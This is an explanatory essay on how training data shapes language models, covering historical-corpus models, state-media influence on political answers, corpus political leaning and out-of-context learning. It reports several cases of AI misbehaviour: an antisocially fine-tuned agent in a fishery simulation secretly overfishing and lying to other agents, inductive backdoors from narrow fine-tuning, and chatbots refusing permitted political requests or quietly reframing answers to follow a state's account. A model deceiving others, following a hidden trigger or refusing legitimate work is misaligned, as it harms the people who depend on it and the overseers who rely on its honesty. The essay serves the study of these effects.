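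Similarly, 78.6% of Kocur's Polish text comes from the Jagiellonian Digital Library in Kraków. The Internet Archive supplied nearly all the text, and 94% of the documents taken from it are issues of periodicals. About 62% appeared in Austria-Hungary and only 23% in the Russian Empire, which included Warsaw. Poland's National Library holds the best collection of the period's press, but its server blocked access to the text when Kocur was building the corpus in the summer of 2026. The corpus therefore contains nothing from that collection, and a reader could not detect the omission from the model's output.

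The models can still be useful as evidence despite these selections. If a model trained on Kraków's periodicals readily completes a phrase with an antisemitic stereotype, the stereotype was very probably common in the periodicals. Finding out how many Poles believed it requires other sources. Underwood and colleagues sought out books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man and English books printed in Bombay and Tokyo, but they say their benchmark still mostly reflects elite experience.

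### Text from after the cutoff

Leakage occurs when text written after a corpus's cutoff date gets into the corpus. Levine and colleagues filtered talkie's corpus with a classifier for anachronistic phrases, but some later text got through. An early version with 7 billion weights clearly contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, which began in 1933. The 13-billion-weight version also contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

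Library catalogues are one source of the problem because they often date a journal by the year it began, so later volumes can pass a filter on publication date. Luo and colleagues traced a statement about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 to a series on American mineral resources that started in 1882. An early version of TypewriterLM described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because the corpus contained a recent volume of the journal of the US House of Representatives, which has been published since 1789.

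Liu's first attempt dated each Chinese book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines, so it assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting corpus mistakenly included twentieth-century material but contained very little from the two centuries before 1840.

Luo and colleagues measured little leakage when they asked models about events after their cutoffs. The conversational version of talkie showed some correct knowledge of 0.9% of these events, and the TypewriterLM variants of 0.3–0.6%. But the models also failed on most events from before their cutoffs. On a strict test that required the correct year and some further detail, talkie succeeded for 34.5% of these earlier events and the best TypewriterLM variant for 6.2%. A weak model can therefore seem free of leakage because it recalls so little overall.

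Leaked attitudes would be harder to find than leaked facts. Researchers can use a date to identify a leaked sentence about Roosevelt, but a modern editor's introduction to a Victorian novel might convey a modern view of marriage without mentioning any later event. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their tests could miss social values from after 1913.

### A modern judge for a vintage model

Post-training can introduce modern influences even if the training corpus contains only old texts. Levine and colleagues first post-trained talkie on pairs of instructions and answers drawn only from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. Then they had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers, and trained talkie towards the answers Sonnet rated higher. Sonnet's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained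 talkie on selected conversations between itself and Claude Opus 4.6.

Levine and colleagues say that this feedback inevitably made talkie's behaviour less true to its period. Afterwards, the version with 7 billion weights answered in listicles, the numbered lists typical of web articles. The researchers hope to eventually use vintage models as judges instead.

The effect on talkie's prose is less clear. In Chronologic, a classifier estimated when each answer might have been written. Answers from the conversational version of talkie were on average 13 years too modern for the requested date, compared with 30 years for the base model, so post-training seems to have helped talkie follow instructions to write for a particular date. But this test measures style, and talkie's moral verdicts could have shifted without any change in its vocabulary. The Time Machine study doesn't resolve this, partly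 because the paper is inconsistent about whether the talkie it used was instruction-tuned.

Luo and colleagues took a stricter approach with TypewriterLM. Every word in an example answer had to come from the pre-1913 passage the answer was based on, apart from a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". Even so, Claude Opus wrote the instructions for the first thousand examples, and modern models helped choose which examples to keep.

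### Archaic bird names

A model can also sound as if it dates from the nineteenth century while retaining what it learned about later times. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a modern model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and named the electric telegraph as a major recent invention.

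A list of bird names contains nothing about telegraphs, so the model must have learned about them in pretraining. The result fits the persona account of Marks and colleagues: most people who used those names lived in the nineteenth century, so the fine-tuning made that kind of speaker more likely. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a rubric for detecting such a persona. One condition is that the model treats a nineteenth-century date as the present, and an evasive answer does not count.

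Training on old texts does not always make a model more likely to state the views in them. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers took a model with only 110 million weights and fine-tuned it on astronomy texts that put the Earth at the centre of the universe. The model stated this view in 3.3% of its continuations before the fine-tuning and 1.9% after. The fine-tuning mainly changed its style. One possible reason is that such a small model had not already learned to imitate a premodern astronomer in any depth. A larger pretrained model in the same project could already produce premodern astronomy when given a suitable prompt.

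Modern models now imitate the past better than talkie does when writing freely. On Chronologic's tasks that require a passage suited to a particular writer and date, GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and the conversational talkie scored 32.9. But Underwood and colleagues found that the leading models exaggerate, putting "thee" and "thou" into nineteenth-century dialogue where they don't belong and making female characters too pious. These exaggerations resemble later writers' portrayals of the past, although the study did not trace them to particular training texts.

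A vintage model can get later events wrong because its training texts predate them. When Kocur asked the largest Polish model when the Berlin Wall fell, it answered 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, apparently treating the union as a dynastic one. A modern model playing a nineteenth-century character could give the same answers, but it would also have learned the real dates. Its answers alone would not show which account it represents as true, so researchers have to use probes to examine this.

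## How political control and political leaning of sources reach a model

A government that controls the press affects what newspapers print and what they leave out, so it intervenes earlier than a library, which can only choose among existing texts. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such control already affects the answers of American chatbots, although the governments concerned have no authority over the companies that build them.

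Influence through sources doesn't require a developer to decide how a model should answer, and a government can exercise it without having language models in mind. In control by developers, by contrast, a company, or a state that regulates the company, makes that decision and uses post-training, filters or hidden instructions to carry it out. Public concern has mostly been about developers. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, reporters noticed how closely its answers followed Beijing's positions. In the US, xAI acknowledged that a change to the software behind its chatbot Grok had steered it towards a particular political topic.

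Waight and colleagues present six studies and concede that the results of each one alone could have other explanations. Their case depends on how well the studies fit together.

### Scripted news in an open corpus

China's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripts to print. Earlier research had identified 530,694 articles from 2012 to 2022 that probably followed such scripts. Waight and colleagues added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought and carries approved news. They call the combined collection state-coordinated media.

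They then searched for this text in CulturaX, an open training corpus built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They counted a page as a match if its five-word sequences overlapped with those of a state-coordinated article by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above this threshold. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, and the other 95%. Of 189 million Chinese documents, 3.1 million (1.64%) matched.

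The share was much higher among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so removing every official website from the corpus would leave most of this text in place.

The matching documents outnumber those from Chinese-language Wikipedia by 41 to 1. That ratio overstates the gap, because it counts copies of state text anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia's own pages. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12 to 1.

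OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the second study looked for traces of it in their models' output. The study took 1,000 20-word phrases distinctive of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words of each phrase, and checked whether it closely reproduced the rest. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases. These rates were at least as high as those for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX, even though the state-coordinated phrases were harder to predict.

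Both studies are descriptive. They show that commercial models were very likely trained on this text, but not whether the text changed any of the models' answers about politics.

### What scripted news did to Llama

To test that directly, researchers would have to train large models from scratch with and without the text, which is prohibitively expensive. Waight and colleagues instead continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model that had seen very little Chinese. They trained separate copies on three kinds of Chinese documents:

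- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic, date and length
- general web pages from CulturaX with no match to state-coordinated media

The researchers saved a version of each copy after every 6,400 documents, gave all the saved versions the same training in following English instructions, and asked them 144 questions in Chinese about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer of a Llama without the extra Chinese text. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two sets of documents also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

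When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the model trained on 64,000 general web pages both answered yes. The model trained on 64,000 unscripted news articles answered no and described a hybrid system. The model trained on the same number of scripted articles called China a democracy and referred to "people's democracy", a Communist Party phrase.

Of the six studies, only this one changes the training text and measures the effect, so only it shows text causing a change in political answers. The comparison between the two sets of news articles is the most informative about framing. Both sets came from state-controlled media and covered similar subjects in the same years, so language and topic can't easily explain the difference. Something about how the scripted articles present those subjects made Llama's answers more favourable.

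The size of the effect is a poor guide to how much propaganda affects commercial models. Every document added in the scripted condition was state propaganda, compared with less than 2% of documents in CulturaX, and Llama 2 had been trained on little other Chinese text that could offset it. Documents added late in training also influence a model more. The 80% figure is how often an answer was more favourable, whether by a single word or a complete reversal.

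The effect was strongest when the researchers asked in Chinese. It also appeared in Japanese and, less strongly, in Korean, both of which share some tokens with Chinese. It appeared in English too. If commercial models had learned from the same material, they should praise the Chinese government more in Chinese than in English.

### The same question in Chinese and in English

The fourth study tested this prediction by putting political questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. The researchers then translated the answers so that both answers in each pair were in the same language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which answer came from which prompt, chose the one more favourable to the subject. They picked the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance, for questions about other subjects.

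The researchers extended the test to more models, using language models as judges. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but questions about Britain or the US showed no clear pattern. A press that follows the Chinese government's foreign policy might produce the results for Russia and North Korea, which are harder to explain by national pride among Chinese writers.

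The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions that real people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites, and the gap appeared again. Half of the political requests in the ChatGPT sample were for help writing text such as school essays or work documents, rather than for an opinion. A user may copy the framing into such text without having asked about it.

These audits varied the language of the question, so they can show that language affects the answer. Attributing that effect to state media is an inference, because Chinese-language text written without official involvement may also be more favorable to China than English text is, and a developer could have tuned the model differently in the two languages. The audits also measure only the difference between the Chinese and English answers. The Chinese answers could be too generous, the English ones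 too harsh, or both, and English-language sources also have national perspectives.

### From China to 37 other countries

If state control of the press causes this pattern, other countries should show it too. For their sixth study, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that each contain at least 70% of the speakers of their official language. Turkmen text, for example, mostly reflects Turkmenistan's media, whereas Spanish text comes from many countries with different governments. They asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions in English and in the local language, using 4,941 prompts in all, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

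The less free a country's press, the more the answers in the local language favoured its government compared with those in English. In the countries with the freest press, the local-language answers were about as favourable as the English ones or slightly less so.

This evidence is correlational. Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much text in their languages is online. The researchers ruled out one alternative explanation by asking about the US and China in the same languages. The pattern disappeared, so the models are not simply more positive about everything in, say, Turkmen. The result also largely held when they compared against Spanish or Chinese instead of English. The researchers can't tell from these checks whether the cause is a controlled press or people who sincerely write favorably about their government. Censorship makes the two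 hard to tell apart even for people who live there.

Most of these audits date from 2023 to early 2025, and the researchers have since repeated them on newer models. Messing, who co-wrote the paper, reports a correlation of −0.89 across the 37 countries and China between press freedom and the advantage that the local language gives a government. In *Model Audit*, a page on the team's website, all nine models tested, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3, were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Unlike the original paper, the new audits exclude questions that a model refused to answer, which matters more for some models than others. According to *Cross-National Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions about the various countries and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%.

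The newer models also completed more of the state-coordinated phrases. Part of the increase may come from a change in method, since *Memorization Evidence* explains that only the newer models were told to continue the text without comment. But the language gap persisted, so the original results are unlikely to have been specific to early chatbots.

### Left and right in open corpora

A source can have a political leaning without any government directing it. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured the leaning of the English text used to train three open model families: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They drew random samples of about 145,000 to 474,000 documents from six datasets, leaving out collections of code and mathematics, and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

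| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Midtraining of OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
| Dolci DPO | Preference optimisation of OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

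Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, and the real gap may be larger, because the labelling missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones. The post-training data contain less political content than the pretraining data, but that content leans more heavily to the left. Developers assemble these smaller datasets deliberately, though they may not have chosen the political balance.

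There is no agreed correct balance between left and right documents, so the ratios can't measure how far a corpus departs from one. Ceron and colleagues do not argue for equal numbers of each. The neutral category also combines centrist documents with nonpolitical ones, and drawing the line between left and right differently would change the ratios.

Ceron and colleagues next compared the datasets with the models trained on them on eight policy issues, such as expanding the welfare state, restricting migration and protecting the environment. For each issue, they gave a dataset the score

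(S − O)/(S + O)

where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O the number that oppose it. If 60 documents support a policy and 40 oppose it, the score is 0.2. They scored the models from their agreement or disagreement with 239 statements taken from European voting-advice websites. They asked about each statement 2,160 times, in 72 different wordings, because models often change their answer when the wording changes.

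The scores of datasets and models had an average correlation of 0.88. For OLMo 3, the correlation was already above 0.9 before post-training. Law and order was the issue on which most of the datasets leaned least and the models' stances were weakest.

### What a correlation over eight issues can show

A correlation of 0.88 means that policies with more support in a dataset also tend to have more support from the model, but the model and the dataset can still be on opposite sides of an issue. If a model's score on every issue were half the dataset's score plus 0.3, the correlation would be 1, yet the model would score +0.2 on an issue where the dataset scored −0.2.

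The correlations are also based on only eight issues, so a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Falcon's correlation with RefinedWeb was 0.88, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia and the Pile, the correlation was 0.66 and the interval includes zero, partly because Pythia gave so many invalid answers. Five of the seven comparisons behind the average come from versions of OLMo 3, so they are far from independent.

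The eight issues are also correlated. People who favour a larger welfare state tend to favour environmental protection and oppose restrictions on migration. If a dataset and a model both lean left for unrelated reasons, they will still agree on most of the eight issues.

The results are also hard to interpret because the four pretraining and midtraining datasets resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96 across the issues. If a model's correlation with one dataset is 0.88, and that dataset's correlation with another is 0.96, the model's correlation with the second dataset must be at least 0.71, whether or not it trained on that dataset. We therefore can't tell from the results whether Falcon reflects RefinedWeb in particular or the leaning of English web text in general.

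Ceron and colleagues measure a left-leaning skew in the training data and find a similar pattern in base models, which counts against the idea that post-training alone creates the leaning. They describe the correlation as associative and say it does not show that changing the data would change the model by a proportional amount. The Llama experiment provides evidence that changing the data changes the model, though it addresses a narrower question about Chinese news and uses a much higher concentration of the relevant text.

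### What developers add

If the mix of sources alone explained a model's political leaning, a Chinese-built model should favour Beijing more in Chinese, where state media are more common, than in English. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) put ten questions about Taiwan's status to 17 models in both languages. DeepSeek Chat showed the opposite pattern, passing five questions in Chinese but only one in English. Ko suggests that the company may have tuned its English answers for a foreign audience, but acknowledges that this is speculative.

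The result is fragile. Ko's test gives a probability of 0.046 that a gap this large would arise by chance, the only significant result in the study. But the test relies on an approximation that works badly for small numbers, and only four questions had different outcomes in the two languages. The exact probability that all four would differ in the same direction by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125. The script could also explain the gap. Ko wrote the Chinese questions in Traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan but not in mainland China, and these may have led the model to draw on Taiwanese text.

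The scoring also reflects one side of the dispute. Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature, and an answer passed only if it acknowledged the sovereignty and self-government of the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name. A model could fail either by presenting Beijing's claim as fact or by declining to take a position. The scores therefore measure agreement with one view of Taiwan's status, much as a mainland official's benchmark would measure agreement with another.

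Other evidence of developers' control is stronger. In Ko's test, asking Alibaba's Qwen3 Max whether Taiwan is a country returned an error code instead of an answer. A model can't learn such an error code from newspapers, so a filter in the service probably blocked the question. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of their prompts, in both languages.

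DeepSeek V4 Pro also shows that the gap between languages can understate influence on a model. Its Chinese answer was more favourable to China than its English answer in only 59% of comparisons, a small gap by the standards of the audit, because its English answers were already strongly favourable. *Cross-Model Audit* avoids this problem by comparing different models in the same language, and ranks V4 Pro as the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. V4 Pro's odds of giving the more favourable answer were about 40 times those of the average model. DeepSeek may use different training text from its American competitors, so even this comparison can't isolate the effect of tuning.

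Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tried to measure both influences at once. They showed nine models politically sensitive images, such as the photograph of a man blocking tanks in Beijing in 1989, or named the subject without an image. They then recorded whether each answer advanced the Chinese government's account. Asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of such an answer, with a similar effect on Chinese-built models and the others. Separately, the Chinese-built models gave such answers 1.6 to 3.2 times as often as the others, depending on which language model judged the answers.

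Language had a similar effect across developers, as we would expect if shared Chinese sources influenced every model and Chinese developers then added something of their own. But the study included only two non-Chinese models, and a developer's nationality is a proxy for undisclosed differences in data and tuning. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, outright refusals became rarer while answers that followed the official account became more common. Unlike a refusal, an answer that describes detention camps in Xinjiang as training centres gives the user no sign that anything is missing.

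American developers' choices also affect political answers. The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up to review its content decisions, tested ten models from DeepSeek and five American companies in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026). Its researchers used an Australian internet address and asked the models for material criticising political leaders. *An Export We Don't Want*, also by the Board, reports an average refusal rate of 34% for countries that criminalise such criticism and 14% for countries that don't.

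Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer against Xi Jinping and produced all five against Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests, whichever country they concerned. The Board could not determine the cause, according to Fortune (2026). Google's Gemini 3 Pro, however, usually cited laws against insulting the monarch when it refused to criticise the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. One plausible explanation, which requires no request from the Thai government, is that the model learned about the laws from its corpus and its developer's safety training made it cautious about anything illegal.

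Some models from outside China also favour their home country. Loaiza (2025) compared six models' ratings of press freedom with a human benchmark. The models generally rated countries lower than the benchmark did, but five of the six rated their home country more favourably than this general tendency would predict.

### State media from 136 countries

Waight and colleagues expect influence through sources to be strongest when an institution publishes a great deal, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that is used mainly in one country and has little other text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) helps show where these conditions may hold. Li, Haider and colleagues searched the web collection FineWeb for state media and found 118 million articles in 114 languages. They count an outlet as state media if a government owns, runs or heavily influences it, and they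 use an outside database to separate outlets under government editorial control from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC.

The US supplies the most English-language pages (15.7 million), followed by Russia (8.3 million). China supplies 2.4 million. More than half of the American pages count as controlled because in 2025 the database reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America. A year earlier, all of them would have counted as independent.

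State media make up less than 1% of English web text. Controlled outlets' share of English state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Reclassification explains only part of this rise, because the share still goes from 33% to 82% using the database's 2022 labels for every year. Around 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled. Their share jumped after mid-2024 because independent outlets began blocking the programs that collect web pages, and the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold. When an independent broadcaster withholds its articles from AI companies, controlled outlets make up a larger share of the state-media pages that remain.

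The shares are much larger in languages with less text online. State media account for 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the corpus, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian. Controlled outlets supply somewhat more than half of the Uyghur and Belarusian state-media pages. But the shares are also high for Norwegian Nynorsk (7.7%), Māori (6.8%) and Scottish Gaelic (6.4%), where all the state-media pages come from independent public broadcasters. A model could pick up these broadcasters' choice of topics and wording in the same way, although no government dictated them. A smaller study of vaccination schedules by Waight and colleagues suggested that public health agencies also influence models' answers in their countries' languages.

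For Chinese, Li and colleagues put the share at 0.2%, while Waight and colleagues found 1.64%. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, whereas Waight and colleagues looked for copied wording anywhere. Only 12% of those copies were on known government or news sites, and 12% of 1.64% is about 0.2%, so the two results are compatible. The corpora and definitions differ, so the close agreement may be partly luck. But if state text spreads as widely in other languages as it does in Chinese, the shares for Uyghur or Belarusian are underestimates too.

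The Russian and Ukrainian state media articles differ in framing as well as quantity. Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian ones wrote that Russia "annexed" it. The sample contained about 216,000 English-language articles from the Russian outlets and 4,000 from the Ukrainian ones, and more than 1,100 of the 1,476 topics appeared only in the Russian articles. A model trained on this sample would learn both words for Crimea, but on most other subjects its training data would contain only the facts that Russian outlets selected.

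Li and colleagues tested whether state media can affect a model's answers through retrieval rather than training. In retrieval, a system searches a collection of documents and adds the results to the prompt. Using 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, they found that giving four models articles from a country's state media shifted their answers towards that country's claims. The shift was greatest with English-language articles, which governments mostly write for foreign readers. When the models received articles from all the claimants together, their answers varied less between languages.

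The researchers also report that retrieving state media made the answers less factual in half of the 16 settings they tried, while retrieving from Wikipedia usually made them more factual. But they measured factuality by agreement with Wikipedia, which gives Wikipedia an advantage. The shift towards each claimant's position doesn't depend on that measure, and it required no change to the models' weights. A chatbot could therefore repeat state media's framing after a web search even if its developer had removed state media from the training corpus.

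State media can shape a model's output even if no government plans to influence AI. State outlets rarely need subscribers, so they can publish for free, and Common Crawl collects free pages more easily than paywalled ones. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, Waight and colleagues write that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately influenced AI in the past, though they expect governments to try.

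## How descriptions in training documents become behaviour

Scripted news about China changed what Llama wrote about China. Training text can also change how a model acts when a prompt casts it in a role. A model that has read many differently worded statements that a certain chatbot answers in German may answer in German when asked to reply as that chatbot, even if the prompt never mentions German. This is out-of-context learning, in which a model acts on a statement it learned in training that is not in the prompt. The term "out-of-context" comes from *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023).

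A model trained to predict the next word can lower its loss by using descriptions to predict behaviour. For example, a review that describes a novelist's clipped sentences helps the model predict the next page of that novelist's work. When a prompt describes the model as an AI assistant, everything in its training data about AI assistants may inform its predictions in the same way.

### From a statement to an action

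Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, invented seven chatbots with one habit each. Pangolin answers in German, for example, and Albatross answers incorrectly. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, on descriptions of the chatbots but no sample conversations, and then asked it to reply as each chatbot. When the training set repeated a single description of each chatbot 300 times, the model showed the right habit in at most 6% of its answers, not clearly better than the 2% before fine-tuning. Replacing the repeats with 300 different phrasings of each description raised the figure to 17%.

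Acting on a description was harder for the models than reciting it. Even the smallest models learned to state what each chatbot does. But when the prompt identified a chatbot only indirectly, for example by the company that made it, a model had to combine information from two documents. The best model succeeded only 9% of the time.

Berglund and colleagues also trained a model on conflicting descriptions of chatbots, attributed to two made-up news sources. For some chatbots, the training set included further text that agreed with one source or the other. When this text agreed with one of the sources, TechNews, 75% of the time, the model gave the TechNews description for 92% of the remaining chatbots. It had evidently learned which source to rely on, though the test only required it to recall descriptions, not to act on them.

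Descriptions can also affect what a model discovers in later training. In another experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a small Llama model for positive film reviews, with a much larger reward for writing in German. The prompt mentioned Pangolin but not German. After 500 training steps, a model previously trained on documents about Pangolin wrote 88% of its reviews in German, while a model without those documents never found the larger reward.

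Descriptions have much less influence when sample conversations conflict with them. In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on conversations in which an assistant refused all medical questions. They added statements that the assistant should answer questions about certain parts of the body, none of which came up in the conversations. The statements raised the log odds of answering by 0.58. Meinke and Evans describe this as a rise from a 1% chance to 3%, but it multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which would raise 1% to just under 2%. In a similar task, the effect grew surprisingly little between models with 330 million and 175 billion weights.

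A model can learn a generalisation even if no training document states it. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports experiments in which models worked out a fact from many training examples that each gave only part of it. In others, models that had learned to choose the risky option described themselves as risk-takers. Models can also reason from behaviour to a description. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) tests whether a model can use descriptions from its training to work out which chatbot produced a set of sample answers.

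### Moral assertions and concrete details

Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, tested which wordings change a model's stance on animal welfare. They wrote 1,000 pairs of short passages, 100 for each of ten linguistic features. The passages in each pair covered the same topic but differed in that feature. In one pair about animals trapped in ventilation shafts, the first passage refers to a "moral duty" to free them and the "cruelty" of neglecting them, while the second refers to a "protocol" and contamination risk.

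For each feature, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a base model on the 100 passages with the feature and another on the 100 without it. They then gave each copy 50 questions, each with two prepared answers. One answer favoured animal welfare, and the other acknowledged the concern but reached a different conclusion. The two answers shared nearly all their vocabulary about animals, so a model couldn't favour one merely because it had seen words such as "suffering" more often.

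The preference score is the average log probability per token of the first answer minus that of the second. For each feature, the table gives the difference in this score between the copy trained with that feature and the copy trained without it, averaged over five training runs.

| Feature | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
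| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 |
| Evaluative claims | +0.164 | +0.039 |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severity of harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Present rather than past | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| First person | +0.003 | Not significant |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

Moral vocabulary strengthened the preference for animal welfare in both models, while concrete sensory detail weakened it. Passages in which a crew member felt cold steel and heard claws scraping the duct produced a weaker preference than abstract operational prose did. Brazilek and Dunn conclude that text has to assert a position to transmit it, because describing a scene transmits only the scene. Earlier research on people, by contrast, found that absorption in a concrete story changed attitudes more than direct argument did.

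The experiment supports some parts of this conclusion better than others. Certainty and hedging are near opposites, so they should have had opposite effects. They did in Llama, but in Mistral hedging had a clear effect and certainty had none. The style of the prepared answers may also explain some of the results. Brazilek and Dunn note that the answers favouring animals were slightly more declarative and the others more concessive. Training on assertive prose could make the answers favouring animals more likely through style alone. The pairs on severity also differ in their facts as well as their framing, since an animal bleeding from deep cuts is worse off than one resting calmly.

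Both base models already preferred the answer favouring animals on 48 of the 50 questions before fine-tuning, so the passages mostly did not create a new stance. Most of the Llama copies ended with a weaker preference than the original model, and the wording of the passages affected how much weaker it became. For example, training with emotion words lowered the score from 0.774 to 0.656, while training without them lowered it to 0.485.

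### What a model reads about its users

Text about people can also change how a model treats them. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) used a language model to write four sets of about 12,000 documents describing how people use AI chatbots. The sets covered the same tasks in the same genres, such as news articles and policy briefs, but attributed different motives to most users. In the prosocial set, for example, researchers use an AI literature review to make findings accessible to the public, while in the antisocial set they use it to leave out contrary evidence and mislead funders. The other two sets described users who pursued legitimate personal goals and users who just wanted to finish the task.

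Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B, an open Alibaba model, on each set. Each copy came to endorse the account of users in its training set, and a probe fitted to the original model also scored that account as truer than the rival ones. Antisocial training also lowered the model's ratings of how good and how safe the world is.

The models then played a trust game, in which a model starts with $10 and sends some of it to another player, who receives triple that amount and may return a share. Models with antisocial training sent less to unfamiliar people than models with prosocial training, though both sent more than the original Qwen. The contrast was sharpest after a record of ten exchanges in which the other player had returned little. The antisocial model then sent $0.08 when a person would decide the return and $7.19 when a random device with the same record would decide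 it. Its caution depended on a person making the decision, so a general reluctance to part with money can't explain it.

After antisocial training, the model also attributed bad intent to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. Despite this, it helped more with malicious requests than the original model did, and only slightly less with harmless ones.

The last test was a simulated fishery in which five agents shared a lake that held 100 tons of fish. Whatever remained after each month's catch doubled, up to 100 tons, so the agents could each take 10 tons a month without depleting the lake. Five copies of the original model kept the fishery going for all 12 months in every run. When Kumar and colleagues replaced one of them with an antisocial copy, none of the 15 groups lasted the year, and they survived 3.7 months on average. In one run, the antisocial agent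 privately planned to take 12 tons because the excess "can be easily explained away", then told the others it had made a mistake. With a prosocial replacement, 14 of the 15 groups lasted the year.

Distrust alone does not explain that deceit. The documents described people exploiting others, and in the fishery the model played one of several characters with names such as Luke. It may have used these descriptions to predict what its character would do. The persona account suggests this explanation, but Kumar and colleagues found that limiting the model's drift from its usual assistant persona barely changed its beliefs or how much it sent in the trust game.

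Gloomy text alone does not produce these effects, since training on accounts of misfortune that was nobody's fault did not reproduce them. Even when antisocial documents made up only 1% of the fine-tuning tokens, the model endorsed the antisocial account in 64.4% of tests, compared with 13.3% after training on web text alone. However, fine-tuning was a short final stage, where text tends to have more influence than it would in the middle of pretraining.

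Some of the behaviour may be a side effect of fine-tuning. Groups of only prosocial copies lasted the year in just 6 of 15 runs, worse than the original model. Some results also changed when Kumar and colleagues repeated the study on a model from the OLMo 3 family. Prosocial training again led to larger transfers than antisocial training, but the prosocial copy did not expect more money back, and the original OLMo often failed to sustain the fishery by itself.

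### The hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment

The web contains a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive people, resist being switched off or seize power. This writing includes science fiction, news and the work of safety researchers who want to prevent such behaviour. They call it misaligned because it departs from what developers intend. In March 2025, Alex Turner argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* that training a powerful model to predict such text makes it more likely to adopt bad goals.

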